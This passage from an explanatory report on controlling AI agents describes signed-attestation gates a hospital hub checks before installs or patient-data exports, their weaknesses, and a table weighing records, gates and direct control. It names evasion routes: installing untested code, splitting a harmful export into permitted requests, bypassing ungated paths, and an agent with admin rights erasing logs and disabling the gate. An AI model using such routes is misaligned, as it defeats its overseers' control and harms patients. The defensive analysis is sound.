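4. *The fixed policy.* The hub applies a rule that people wrote beforehand. The code must have passed its tests, with at least 80% of it covered, and at least two reviewers must have approved it. There must be no unresolved comments and no serious security flaws. The same facts always produce the same decision, and the hub refuses anything that the rule doesn't permit.
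5. *The logged decision.* If the request passes, the hub installs the software itself or gives the agent a permit for that one action. It records the decision and all the evidence in a tamper-evident log, so that an outsider can repeat the check.

The agent carries the evidence but can't forge it, because it doesn't have the services' keys. The identifier prevents it from reusing last week's approvals, much as a nonce prevents a server from replaying an old attestation. The expiry time limits how much can change between the check and the act. If the scanner finds no flaws at noon and its statement lasts five minutes, the hub could still approve the software after someone discovers a flaw at 12:03, but it couldn't rely on yesterday's scan.

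This approach avoids both problems with records. The agent can't act without the evidence, so the approach works even if the agent doesn't fear penalties, and nobody has to rush to stop harm that has already started. Nobody has to understand the model either. The hub needs facts about the code, which the three services can establish without knowing why the agent wrote it.

In the example, the testing service's sample statement contains the intent identifier but no hash of the code it tested. An agent could therefore have one version tested and install another, unless the request names the exact version and every service checks it. Including a hash of the tested code in each statement would prevent this.

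The hospital could use the same method for exports from its own network. Before the agent sends a record to another clinic, the hub might require signed consent from the patient records office, confirmation from a directory that the address belongs to the clinic, and a clinician's approval of the specific document. The agent could still draft letters without approval.

### What gets through a gate

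Salfeld-Nebgen acknowledges that the signed statements can be false, like any other attestation. Someone who stole the security scanner's key could approve any number of flaws. Using several sources limits the damage, because the thief would still need genuine results from the testing service and the reviewers. But each source normally attests to a different fact, so the others wouldn't expose the scanner's false statement.

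A gate also governs only the actions that someone has designated as high-risk. If it covers installations but not changes to settings, an agent could still break the live system by changing a setting. Oswal and Cadeddu describe a broader version of this problem. Anyone in a company who can call a model over the internet can create an agent, and the system that grants permission can't detect an agent that never asks for it. They have written software to look for such agents but have not yet connected it to their running system.

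Systems behind the gate must also refuse any action that arrives without a permit, because one path around the gate is enough to defeat it, as with a reference monitor. Fatmi assumes they do. In one of Fatmi's tests, the receiving program was set up to require a permit, and all 10,000 attempts to call a tool directly failed. This shows that the permit check works, but not that a hospital could add it to every old system it owns.

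The hardest limit to fix is that an agent can divide a harmful goal into permitted steps. An agent could move a thousand patients' records to one clinic by requesting them individually, with valid consent and approval each time. A gate that checks each request separately would allow all of them. Salfeld-Nebgen suggests adding human review of unusual patterns, and the hub's log would help with that. So even a hospital with a gate needs to read its audit records. It could also cap exports in its policy, at 20 a day for example, but an agent could stay below the cap by spreading its requests over more days.

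Gates can also delay or block legitimate work. Fatmi's software took a negligible median of 2.24 milliseconds to reach and record a decision on an ordinary workstation, but it didn't have to collect statements from outside services. Salfeld-Nebgen accepts that collecting them may add too much overhead for routine work, and reports no measurements. Oswal and Cadeddu add that a gate that refuses by default also refuses when it breaks down. If the hospital's hub failed overnight, the agent couldn't send an urgent record to an emergency department. Staff would need a manual alternative, and somebody would have to guard it and log its use.

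### Records, a gate or direct control

A gate works only where the governing party controls something the act must pass through. The hospital controls its database and its network, but the vendor would control any gate on its own servers. States have the same difficulty with each other, and they can't put a gate in front of a rival's system they haven't found. Baker and colleagues warn that some checks would not reveal large AI systems operating out of public view, such as disinformation farms.

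If records would come too late and there is nowhere to put a gate that could stop the act, the remaining option is direct control, such as running the software on one's own machines or removing the agent's access before it starts. A party without that control has to decide whether to withhold its data, go without the system or accept the risk.

The table applies these tests to six cases. "Observable" means someone other than the governed party can reliably tell a violation from permitted conduct.

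| Case | Reversible? | Penalty-sensitive? | Independently observable? | What is needed | Why |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent pays the wrong supplier | Yes, for a day | No | Yes, from the bank's records | Records | Checks every eight hours leave time to recall the payment |
| An agent blanks an allergy list, and the log shows only an "update" | Yes, if somebody notices | No | No | A gate, at least until the log keeps the old text | Nobody will restore a list without knowing that it is gone |
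| A carmaker sells cars that exceed the emissions limit | No | Yes | Yes, by road tests | Records | A large enough fine and a fair chance of detection make cheating unprofitable |
| An agent sends patient data through the hospital's network to an outside address | No | No | Yes, from the hospital's own logs | A gate | The logs would reveal the export too late, but the hospital controls the way out |
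| A vendor secretly sells patient data from its own servers | No | Yes | No | Direct control of the servers, or no data sent to them | The chance of detection is too low to deter the vendor, which would also control any gate |
| An agent has administrator rights over the systems that record and restrict it | No | No | No | Direct control, starting with removal of those rights | The agent could erase the records and switch off a gate |
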